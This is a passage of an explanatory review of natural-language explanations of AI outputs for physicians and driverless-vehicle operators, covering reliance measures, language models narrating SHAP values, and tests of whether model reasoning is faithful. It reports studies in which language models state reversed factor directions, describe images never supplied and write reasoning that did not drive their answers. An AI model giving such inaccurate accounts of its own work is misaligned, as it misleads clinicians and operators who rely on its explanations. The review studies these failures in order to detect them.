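# Explaining AI Predictions and Actions to Physicians and Autonomous-Vehicle Operators in Natural Language

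## What is an explanation for, and how can we tell whether it worked?

Artificial intelligence now advises physicians on scans, test results and treatments, and it drives vehicles with nobody at the wheel. In both settings a person can accept or overrule the system, but usually can't see how it reached its output. Explainable AI is research that tries to make this reasoning understandable. Some methods produce charts and coloured images. Others produce natural-language explanations, which are written or spoken sentences that explain why a system made a prediction or took an action. Language models have made these explanations easy to produce, either as fixed text beside the output or as answers in a chat. Most controlled experiments on their effect come from medicine, while research on vehicles has relied mainly on passengers and driving simulators.

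*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical version of the medical task. A doctor sees a chest X-ray, some context about the patient and one finding that the AI suggests, such as pneumonia. The doctor also sees a sentence describing the evidence on the scan, for example the abnormality's location and size. The doctor then rates the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The AI is wrong in 30% of cases, and the doctor does not know which ones.

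In the vehicle example, an operator in a control room sees on a screen that a driverless car has stopped because of an object in its lane. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of case that can produce such a message, in which the software has detected something it cannot interpret, perhaps a shadow or a road marking, and a person must decide whether the car can safely drive over it. The physician has a claim to check, whereas the operator has to work out what the software took the thing to be and then make that decision.

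Driverless cars encounter many situations their designers did not foresee. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes robotaxis in 15 US cities encountering events for which they have no scripted response. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones.

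In the interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, some clinicians wanted an explanation to prompt a safety check when they are overloaded. Others wanted it to reinforce or challenge the view they already held. One senior doctor said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink." That reaction is sensible if plausible explanations tend to come with correct predictions, but often nobody has checked whether they do.

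### Who the operators are

The word "operator" covers several jobs, and they call for different information.

| Role | Where the person is | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | In the vehicle | Watches the road and takes the controls when the automation fails |
| Remote assistant | Usually a control room | Gives the vehicle information or permission; the vehicle keeps driving itself |
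| Remote driver | Usually a control room | Steers, brakes and accelerates over a network |
| Fleet monitor | Control room | Watches several vehicles and may release one to continue or order a safe stop |
| Operator of an underwater or aerial vehicle | On a ship or on the ground | Sets a mission and supervises it, often over a weak data link |

A remote operator is anyone outside a road vehicle who monitors it, advises it or drives it over a network. Driving software senses the vehicle's surroundings, plans a path and then operates the steering, throttle and brakes. Shi and colleagues classify an operator as an assistant if the person's input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and as a driver if it goes straight to the controls. A person holding a steering wheel may therefore be an assistant, if the software treats a turn of the wheel as an instruction to go round an object and works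 out the manoeuvre itself.

Unlike operators, passengers have no duty to supervise the vehicle and usually no means of doing so, yet many studies of vehicle explanations recruit them. Finding that an explanation of a sudden stop reassures passengers is useful, but it does not show whether a remote assistant would notice that the explanation was wrong.

### What the screen can show

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals, most of them for diagnosis, and identifies 15 kinds of information in these interfaces. They include patient data, the AI's outputs, explanations of those outputs, and outside evidence such as medical literature.

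A prediction is the system's output, such as "pneumonia" or "this object is an obstacle". Confidence is the probability the system assigns to that output being correct. Calibration is how closely the system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 findings it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. A system can be right most of the time and still be overconfident on hard cases.

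A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. The most common method, SHAP, runs the trained model on different sets of inputs and averages each input's contribution, as *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults* describes in a study of stroke rehabilitation. Most of the cardiovascular clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* found SHAP charts intuitive once someone had explained them. Before that, one admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." One way to address this difficulty is to turn the numbers into sentences.

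For images, the usual counterpart is a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the regions that most influenced the prediction. A counterfactual is a statement of what would have had to differ for the output to change, for example, "If the patient's kidney function had been normal, the system would have predicted a low risk."

An argument is a natural-language explanation that offers evidence for or against a conclusion. For example, "The shadow has a sharp lower edge, which favours fluid over pneumonia" is an argument, and the reader can check it against the scan. "The car stopped because the light was red" explains an action but doesn't argue for anything. Any of these explanations can appear on a dashboard (a point-and-click display of charts and tables) or in a chat interface, where the user types or speaks questions and gets answers in sentences.

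### Convincing, correct and faithful

Suppose a model labels an X-ray "pneumonia" and writes that there is an opacity in the lower right lung. A radiologist looks and finds the opacity, so the explanation is factually correct. It is also plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader. An engineer then blanks out the image, and the model writes the same sentence again because the patient's notes mention fever and a cough. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what caused the output, and this explanation was unfaithful because the opacity did not affect the output. The model may well describe the same opacity in the next feverish patient, even if that patient's lungs are clear.

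*MIRAGE* (2026) ran a version of the blank-image test by giving leading models visual benchmarks with the images removed. For every model on every benchmark, accuracy without the images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. A small model trained only on questions and answers, without images, beat both the leading models and human radiologists on a chest radiology benchmark. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that for 46% of its questions, at least one of five models could answer correctly without the image. A correct answer with an accurate description is therefore weak evidence that the model used the scan.

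Accurate details can also support a wrong conclusion. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate the factual correctness of each explanation separately from the correctness of the finding. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung's air sacs, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly, and participants who were led by that explanation agreed with the error.

### Following the system too much or too little

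Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance means rejecting the system when it is right. Both are outcomes that a researcher can count. Automation bias is a psychological tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It is only one possible cause of over-reliance, which could also result from a radiologist's tiredness or a badly designed screen.

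In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A user may distrust a system and have to depend on it anyway.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moved it. The person gives an estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) names weight of advice as the most common measure:

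weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give an example in which the first estimate is 150, the advice is 163 and the final estimate is 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.38. A weight of zero would mean that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one that they adopted it. Averages usually fall between 0.2 and 0.3, which agrees with Yaniv's (2004) finding, in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, that people give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's.

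The formula does not take the correct answer into account. If the correct answer was 140, the same score of 0.38 would mean that the person had moved away from it. The formula is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. For yes-or-no answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler measure called the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's.

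### A hundred cases

A single score can leave out a lot, as this invented example shows. An AI answers a yes-or-no question in 100 cases and gets 80 right. The table compares what a user does when given only the answers and when given a written explanation with each one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right output | 72 | 78 |
| Rejects a right output (under-reliance) | 8 | 2 |
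| Follows a wrong output (over-reliance) | 8 | 14 |
| Rejects a wrong output | 12 | 6 |
| Outputs followed | 80 | 92 |
| Correct final answers | 84 | 84 |

Accuracy is 84 with or without explanations. Explanations lead the user to follow 12 more of the AI's outputs, 6 right and 6 wrong, so the gains and losses cancel. But the user then catches only 6 of the AI's 20 mistakes, down from 12.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two ways of losing accuracy: following the AI too often or too rarely, and failing to tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. Signal-detection theory, from psychology, allows a rough version of that split here. On a scale where zero is guessing, the user's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones is about 1.5 without explanations and 1.4 with them. That ability hardly changes, but the user's general readiness to agree with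 the AI does.

Whether that change is harmful depends on the consequences of each error. An assistant who rejects a correct "path clear" delays a car, but one who follows a wrong one may cause a collision. Shi and colleagues point out that human permission can lead the software to ignore an object it had already detected. If following a wrong output is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the total harm in the example rises from 32 units to 44. With the weights reversed, as might suit a screening programme in which a doctor who dismisses a correct warning misses a cancer, the total falls from 32 to 20.

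*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern, though with a gain in accuracy. In its experiment, 240 lay people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the AI's verdict decided correctly in 61.8% of cases. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation for every verdict, and decided correctly in 66.9%. This second group followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), although the experiment could not reliably detect a difference in how the groups handled wrong advice. Always agreeing with the AI would have scored 75%, so greater agreement could be expected to raise accuracy even if people were no better at telling right advice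 from wrong.

Acceptance has the same weakness as accuracy. In the invented example it rises from 80 to 92, which a vendor could present as a success. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same acceptance rate can go with very different levels of accuracy. If an AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases, the people's decisions can be anywhere from 33% to 100% accurate, depending on which outputs they follow.

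Asking users what they think of an explanation does not reliably show whether it worked. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, clinicians on average ranked written explanations best and saliency maps worst. They also thought the model with saliency maps was less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. The clinicians' own overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. When the model's advice was wrong, however, they were about six percentage points less accurate with text alone than with saliency maps.

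It is unclear whether physicians' approval of an explanation predicts their behaviour. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians on decisions about blood products before surgery. A clinical explanation raised their acceptance of the AI's advice, and acceptance correlated with trust and satisfaction. But in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) found no correlation between rated usefulness and the attention physicians gave to explanations. Physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they did not pay more attention to the explanations that accompanied the unsafe ones.

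A better test records the user's own answer before showing the AI's, and counts right and wrong AI outputs separately. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) implies that without that first answer, a researcher cannot tell reliance from coincidence. For some of the 72 right outputs that the user "followed", the user may have given the same answer unaided. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them did collect a first answer. But 20 of the 22 also used novices, so most of these measurements come from people with neither a radiologist's training nor a remote operator's responsibility.

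## How is a prediction turned into a written argument?

In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, a model trained on radiologists' reports wrote the explanations. Other systems fill in a fixed template, have a language model put a table of SHAP values into words, or have a language model write out its reasoning along with its answer. Each method starts from different information, so each can introduce different mistakes into the text.

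### One prediction, three explanations

Templates and narrated SHAP values both need a separate prediction model, such as a risk calculator, and a feature-attribution or counterfactual method to analyse its output. SHAP contributions have a convenient property. Added to a starting value, they give the model's output exactly:

output = base value + sum of the contributions of all inputs

The base value is the model's average output for a reference group, before any facts about this patient come in.

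Suppose a patient with chest pain has had an exercise test, and a model estimates the probability of heart disease. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of disease to the probability of no disease. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%, and negative log-odds to less than 50%.

| | Contribution | Running total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
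| Base value | | −1.5 | 18% |
| ST depression (a dip in the heart trace that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood) | +1.2 | −0.3 | 43% |
| Chest pain type | +0.9 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Maximum heart rate | −0.3 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Age | +0.2 | 0.5 | 62% |

The final probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%.

ST depression always contributes 1.2 to the log-odds, but its effect in percentage points depends on the order in which the contributions are added, so a written explanation can't give a single correct figure for it. Added first, as in the table, ST depression raises the probability from 18% to 43%. Added last, it would raise it from 33% to 62%. The table also doesn't show what the model would predict for the same patient without ST depression. Finding that out requires running the model again with the input changed.

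A template might produce this explanation: "Because ST depression is present and the chest pain is typical of angina, the patient most likely has heart disease." It correctly names the two largest contributions but omits the other two inputs. The words "most likely" are part of the template, so they would appear whether the predicted probability was 62% or 99%.

A language model might write a more fluent story: "During exercise the patient's heart muscle ran short of blood, which showed up as ST depression. The chest pain is typical of angina, and at 61 the patient has reached an age when narrowed arteries are common. Together these findings point to heart disease." This version is easier to follow and includes age, but it adds a causal medical explanation that SHAP did not supply. It also leaves out the maximum heart rate, the only factor that lowered the estimate. The three contributions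 in the story add up to a probability of 69%, seven points above the actual estimate. The omission matters more than this difference, because a physician looking for a reason to doubt the prediction would not find the one in the data.

The third version is an argument that includes the evidence on both sides: "The model estimates a 62% probability of heart disease. ST depression raises the estimate most, followed by the type of chest pain, and age raises it slightly. The patient's high maximum heart rate lowers it, but by less than either ST depression or chest pain type raises it." This version takes longer to read and still omits the exact sizes of the contributions and the 18% starting point. It also omits whether the model is well calibrated, so the physician cannot tell how far to trust the 62%.

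### What physicians thought of templates

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) tested templates on the difficult task of diagnosing why a patient briefly lost consciousness. The cause may be an epileptic seizure, a faint (syncope) or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has psychological causes. The symptoms have usually gone by the time a doctor sees the patient, so the diagnosis depends on combining weak clues.

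The researchers built a Bayesian network, a model of the probable links between risk factors, diseases and symptoms, with 36 variables. They then used LIME, a feature-attribution method that varies the inputs and measures how the prediction changes, and a separate program that searched for counterfactuals. Templates turned the results into three kinds of argument, which for one patient who had fainted read roughly as follows:

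- **Attribution:** Because the episodes happen only while standing or walking, and lying down can relieve them, the patient very likely has syncope.
- **Counterfactual:** If the episodes had clear triggers and their course varied a lot, a psychogenic seizure would be most likely. A second sentence did the same for epilepsy.
- **Exclusion:** Because the episodes have no clear triggers and the brain-wave recording shows no signs of epilepsy, an epileptic seizure is unlikely. A second sentence ruled out a psychogenic seizure.

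Eight physicians from two German hospitals read ten real cases. They gave their own diagnosis and explained it before they saw the arguments. They then rated each argument from 1 to 5 on whether it was comprehensible, plausible and complete, and on whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague.

Attribution arguments did best overall, and their lead was clearest in comprehensibility and plausibility. Liedeker and colleagues suggest only one reason, which is that these arguments were simpler. An attribution argument gives two facts about the patient in one sentence. The counterfactual version has four conditions, all about diagnoses the patient does not have, and the physician must reverse each one to get evidence for syncope.

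The attribution arguments may also have had an advantage over the counterfactual ones. If LIME's most important features were not on the medical experts' list of relevant features, the researchers replaced them with less important features that were on it. They describe no such step for counterfactuals. Replacing an odd-looking feature makes an argument more plausible, but it also hides what influenced the network.

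Most physicians would not use any of the three arguments with a colleague, and the wording alone does not explain why. One physician explained the fainting case as "Exclusively while standing and walking, can be mitigated by sitting down", which is almost what the attribution template produced. Physicians also often ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations, but they rated the exclusion arguments low.

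In interviews afterwards, the physicians said they had no information about the reliability of the explanations or the uncertainty of the predictions. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every case, and wanted more detail for complex cases and for less experienced doctors. Some asked for additions such as statistics on similar patients, while others feared more information would overload them.

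A template could easily address the first complaint, since the network already calculates probabilities. The study is weaker evidence about whether such arguments are useful. All the physicians reached the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases, so they were mostly judging explanations for answers they already had.

### Words or charts

All the arguments in that study were in words, so it could not show whether words work better than charts. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of an explanation's content and format in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They used QCancer, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and two methods of feature attribution.

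The two methods were SHAP and Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 resets one input to a healthy baseline value, leaves the rest alone and records how far the prediction changes. It is much easier to describe than SHAP because SHAP averages over many combinations of inputs. One example was a fictitious 65-year-old smoker with a 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. According to the text, difficulty swallowing had increased her risk by 30.793% relative to no difficulty swallowing, so without that symptom the calculator would have put her risk at about 1%.

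The effects computed by the simpler method, Occlusion-1, do not add up to the prediction. The six effects in that explanation total about 108 percentage points, more than three times the woman's risk. The total is this high because her symptoms and habits raise the risk far more together than they would separately, and Occlusion-1 counts much of that joint increase again for each one.

The researchers tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half of each group also saw Occlusion-1 charts, and the other half also saw Occlusion-1 text. Participants rated their understanding of each explanation from 0 to 10.

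| Average rated understanding | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Among the public, the text scored higher than either chart, and the two charts scored about the same. Among the students, the text scored reliably higher than the SHAP chart, but there was no detectable difference between Occlusion-1 as text and as a chart. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor, but the students' ratings give that conclusion little support. Trust ratings were also mixed. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart.

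The experiment did not include a text version of SHAP. The researchers could not see how to describe an average over so many combinations in a short sentence, and they thought a simplified version would be unfair to SHAP. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would prefer SHAP in words.

Participants could also prefer an explanation without understanding it. When asked to pick the correct definition of an explanation's percentages from four options, the public did about as well as chance. The medical students did better than chance only for Occlusion-1, where they were still right just 39% of the time or so.

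### Asking a language model to describe the numbers

Developers now routinely ask language models to write the SHAP text that Rago and colleagues avoided. In the heart-rhythm system from *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, the prompt for each heartbeat contains the predicted label, the confidence, the SHAP base value and the inputs with the largest contributions, each with its name, measured value, SHAP value and direction. The language model turns this into a short report for the clinician. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* describes a system that predicts return visits to psychiatric emergency departments. Its prompt also includes averages for other patients and the thresholds for low and high risk, so the text can show how unusual the patient is.

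Some systems write the explanation in several steps. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) explains the predictions of a model that screens recorded speech for signs of cognitive impairment. A language model first interprets the SHAP value of each spoken word, then interprets separate measures of the speech, such as the variety of vocabulary. It combines the two interpretations and condenses them into a report on the four most important aspects. Because the language model is summarising its own earlier text by the last step, a misreading in the first step can carry through to the report. Two physicians found that the reports matched the patients closely, but they read reports only on cases that the screening model had classified correctly, so their ratings do not show how convincing the reports are when that model is wrong.

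Researchers can count misstatements by checking the text against the SHAP table. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) proposed automatic measures for this. In later versions, a second language model extracts what the text says about each input: its value, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and its rank in importance. A program then compares the answers with the table.

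*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) applied this method to 100 texts by DeepSeek-V3, a language model. The texts came from the worst of four runs, chosen so that there would be errors to repair. Thirty-one had at least one problem, including 13 of the 40 about diabetes or stroke. Even so, 99% of values, 96% of directions and 90% of ranks were correct. But each text described four inputs and had up to twelve details to get right, so even a low error rate could leave a mistake in many explanations.

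*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) compared five models on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education. The table gives the percentage of details each model stated correctly.

| Language model | Values | Directions | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
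| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

Newer models may do better, but the gap between large and small models matters to a hospital that wants to run a small one on its own computers. Errors in direction are the most serious because they turn evidence against a conclusion into evidence for it. In 86% of them, a factor that had counted in the person's favour appeared as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors plausible falsehoods. For example, in the prediction model, one to five years' work experience made employees less likely to leave, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases.

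He and Martens also found that language models tend to replace a feature's surprising contribution with a common-sense one. In medicine, this could hide a fault. If a dangerous symptom lowers a model's risk estimate, the physician needs to know, because the cause may be an error in the training data. If the language model instead writes that the symptom raised the estimate, the explanation sounds sensible but the prediction is still wrong.

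Language models also produce plausible falsehoods when the prompt contains no evidence for the decision. In a third of the cases about school students, all three inputs in the prompt favoured passing, although the system had assigned the student to remedial classes. Two of the language models then described good records as problems, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges". The mismatch arose partly because the threshold for remedial classes was low, at a 10% predicted risk of failing. Medicine also uses low thresholds, and Rago and colleagues cite British guidance to refer patients for suspected cancer at a 3% risk. A patient above that threshold may have mostly reassuring features, and a language model that has to explain the referral may look for alarming ones.

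Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, examined a different problem, missing medical tests. The study used the records of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and a model that predicted who would develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. Kamalov hid the results of up to four expensive tests, then had four language models write a total of 51,200 reports. For the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 86% to 88% of statements about the available tests agreed with the attributions.

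Some of the attributions were misleading before they were passed to a language model. When a test is missing, the prediction model still needs a value for it, and attribution methods assign some of the credit for the prediction to that substitute. Substituted values received 12% to 23% of the total credit, depending on how they were chosen. A report could therefore describe its table correctly and still cite a brain scan that the patient never had. Without special instructions, the open-weight models acknowledged missing tests in only 48% of cases, compared with 88% when the prompt named the missing tests.

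### Checking the text before anyone reads it

One remedy is to return the text to the language model with its errors marked. In a system by He and Martens, a program extracted the details from the text, compared them with the SHAP table and reported any mismatch, and the language model then revised the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated rewriting reduced the number of faulty texts from 30 to 3. When the researchers added an agent to make the prose flow better, 28 faulty texts remained. The agent sometimes suggested grouping similar factors, so that they were no longer in order of importance, or reversing a factor's direction to fit common sense.

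Checking worked less well in Kamalov's study, where it did not make statements about attributions more accurate because the rule-based checker missed most errors of direction. It did help with claims about whether doing a missing test would change the prediction, which are useful to a physician deciding which test to order next. Kamalov checked these claims by restoring the hidden result and running the model again. This raised their accuracy from between 27% and 41% to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for a proprietary one.

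Other developers limit what the language model may write. The pain-management system in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* gives the model only structured results and forbids new diagnoses, treatment recommendations and claims about causes. Instructions alone are a weak safeguard. Van den Bulck and colleagues told their models that the prediction had not used students' health, but nearly half of GPT-4o mini's references to health still described it as affecting the outcome. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* recommends recording the SHAP values and medical sources behind each statement so that someone can trace errors.

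In *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical explanations, the texts covered 94% of the total SHAP contribution and scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.56 for SHAP alone. Coverage is an incomplete check, however, because a text can mention every important factor and still say that one raised the prediction when it actually lowered it.

### Learning from radiologists' reports

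Radiologists often justify a diagnosis as they write it down, as in "Confluent consolidation within the right upper lung worrisome for pneumonia." In *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*, Kayser (2025) used such sentences to create MIMIC-NLE, a collection of explanations for training chest X-ray models.

The explanations came from a public set of 227,827 reports. A program picked out sentences with phrases such as "worrisome for" and "compatible with", removed those about follow-up or imaging technique, and labelled the findings in the rest. With a radiologist's help, Kayser drew up rules to determine which finding was the evidence and which was the conclusion. For instance, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) counted as evidence for pneumonia. This left 38,003 explanations, and Kayser found 92% of a sample of 100 to be correct.

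A model trained on this material works in two steps. An image network converts the scan into numerical features and labels each possible finding as negative, uncertain or positive. For each uncertain or positive diagnosis, a text generator then takes the image features, the labels and the name of the diagnosis, and writes a sentence explaining it. Training also adjusts the image network to reduce errors in the sentence, so the radiologists' explanations can influence which features it learns to extract. Once the model is in use, the sentence cannot change the label because the label is produced first.

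This order is risky when the label is wrong, because the generator still has to explain it and has learned the phrases that radiologists use when the diagnosis is right. The first version of MIMIC-NLE contained explanations only for positive and uncertain diagnoses, so it had no examples of evidence against a diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues used a model of this type in their experiment, which helps explain how a false finding of bleeding in the lungs could come with such a convincing description.

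The reports also contained information that was not in the model's input. Radiologists compare a scan with earlier ones and write that a shadow has "improved", but the model receives only one scan. If it copies this wording, it describes a change without evidence. Kayser removed references to earlier scans from a second version of the collection, which also includes explanations for negative findings.

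An emergency doctor rated explanations for 50 X-rays from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The best model's explanations averaged 2.90, and the radiologists' original sentences averaged only 3.20. This small gap is not strong evidence that the model explains as well as a radiologist, because the doctor lacked the patient's history and earlier scans, which made some of the original sentences hard to confirm, and a second clinician's ratings agreed poorly with the doctor's. Automatic scoring was no more reliable. The model that most often named the same evidence as the radiologists did so partly by writing generic sentences about "opacities", and the doctor gave it the lowest average rating.

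### Reasoning and answer from the same model

A general language model can make the prediction as well as explain it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury* gives the model a written description of an elderly surgical patient, with medical history, blood tests and details of the operation. The model goes through the risk factors for kidney injury and gives a prediction. This chain-of-thought explanation needs neither templates nor a collection of expert explanations.

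Language models produce text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence the answer, unlike the explanations in Kayser's design. But the answer may also depend on parts of the input that do not appear in the reasoning.

A language model's medical knowledge adds to the difficulty, because it lets the model write a good explanation of a prediction without information about how the prediction was made. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model intensive-care patients' data and another model's estimate of their risk of death, but no SHAP values. They compared the factors in its explanations with the three factors with the largest SHAP values. On a scale from zero (no overlap) to one (identical lists),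 the average was 0.17, and half of the 14 cases had no overlap.

The researchers then split the task into steps, one of which applied clinical guidelines. The explanations scored much higher for their use of guidelines and slightly higher for plausibility, but their overlap with SHAP fell to 0.08. They had improved as clinical reasoning but did not describe the risk model any better, though fourteen cases are too few to estimate the size of this effect.

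Language models' explanations of their own predictions can be just as unreliable. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared models' statements about which financial data had affected their answers, and in which direction, with SHAP values for the same models. For Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, agreement averaged 50%, or 57% when the researchers prompted it to give reasons. The researchers suggest that the names of the inputs influenced its statements. A model's explanation might list "missed payments" as raising its estimate of risk because missed payments normally do, even if they had lowered that model's estimate.

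A chain-of-thought explanation usually comes without a table of contributions to check the text against. Testing whether the stated reasons affected the answer requires changing the input or the reasoning and rerunning the model to see whether the answer changes.

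## Does the explanation report what the model actually did?

An X-ray model like Kayser's first predicts a label and then writes an explanation to fit it, so it can produce a fluent justification for any label, right or wrong.

A general language model has a related problem. When a physician asks why it suggested pneumonia, it writes new text to fit the conversation so far, including its own answer, rather than looking up a record of its computation. The explanation may still carry information about that computation, because the same network produced both the answer and the explanation. Researchers have tried to find out how much. They change the evidence an explanation cites to see whether the answer changes, plant a hint in the question to see whether the explanation mentions it, or check whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers.

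### Changing the evidence

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six language models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as a cause of the answer.

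One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts, including the facial features and the heart defect. It gave the same answer when the facial features were removed, but switched to a sign of a blocked bowel when the heart defect was removed. By this test, three of the five concepts had affected its answer.

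Across all six models, 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%), which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But the models may have used several concepts that supported the same answer, so that no single one was needed. A doctor might diagnose a heart attack from chest pain, an abnormal heart trace (ECG) and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The doctor used all three, but may well have made the same diagnosis if any one of these were missing.

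The test also counts random changes in answers. When the researchers reworded the questions without altering their content, three of the six models changed their answers at least as often as when the researchers removed a cited concept. OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, changed 51% of its answers after rewording and 28% after a concept was removed.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. Each step of a model's reasoning had to quote the words it relied on, and the researchers blacked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The researchers call this a lower bound, because removing one quotation at a time misses steps that affect the answer only in combination.

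Checking the reasoning as well as the answer avoids part of the difficulty. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinically meaningful words in exam questions. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic", but Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug. Among the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant words in the reasoning.

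Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that keeping the original answer was defensible in 98.5% of them. Failing to mention the new fact is more suspicious, but some of those omissions may also be reasonable, since an explanation needn't mention a patient's age if age is irrelevant. Another of the study's tests provides stronger evidence. Telling the models to answer without any reasoning did not lower their accuracy. All 11 models were small, though, and larger ones may behave differently.

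Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning instead of the question. For example, if a model has written that a mass is in the right lung, they change "right" to "left" and let the model finish its answer. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, did this with two models that answer questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med switched to the answer implied by the edited reasoning in 73.5% of cases, and MedGemma did so in 61.6%. When the researchers presented the same edited text as outside evidence, the rates were 33.3% and 55.9%, so a low rate can partly reflect how the test presents the edit. Swapping left and right had less effect than any other kind of edit.

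In these two models, then, the written reasoning usually influenced the answer, but that does not show that the reasoning came from the scan. When *MIRAGE* asked leading models about images it had not supplied, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. If a scan fails to upload, a model could describe an imaginary one and then base its conclusion on that description.

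### Planting a hint

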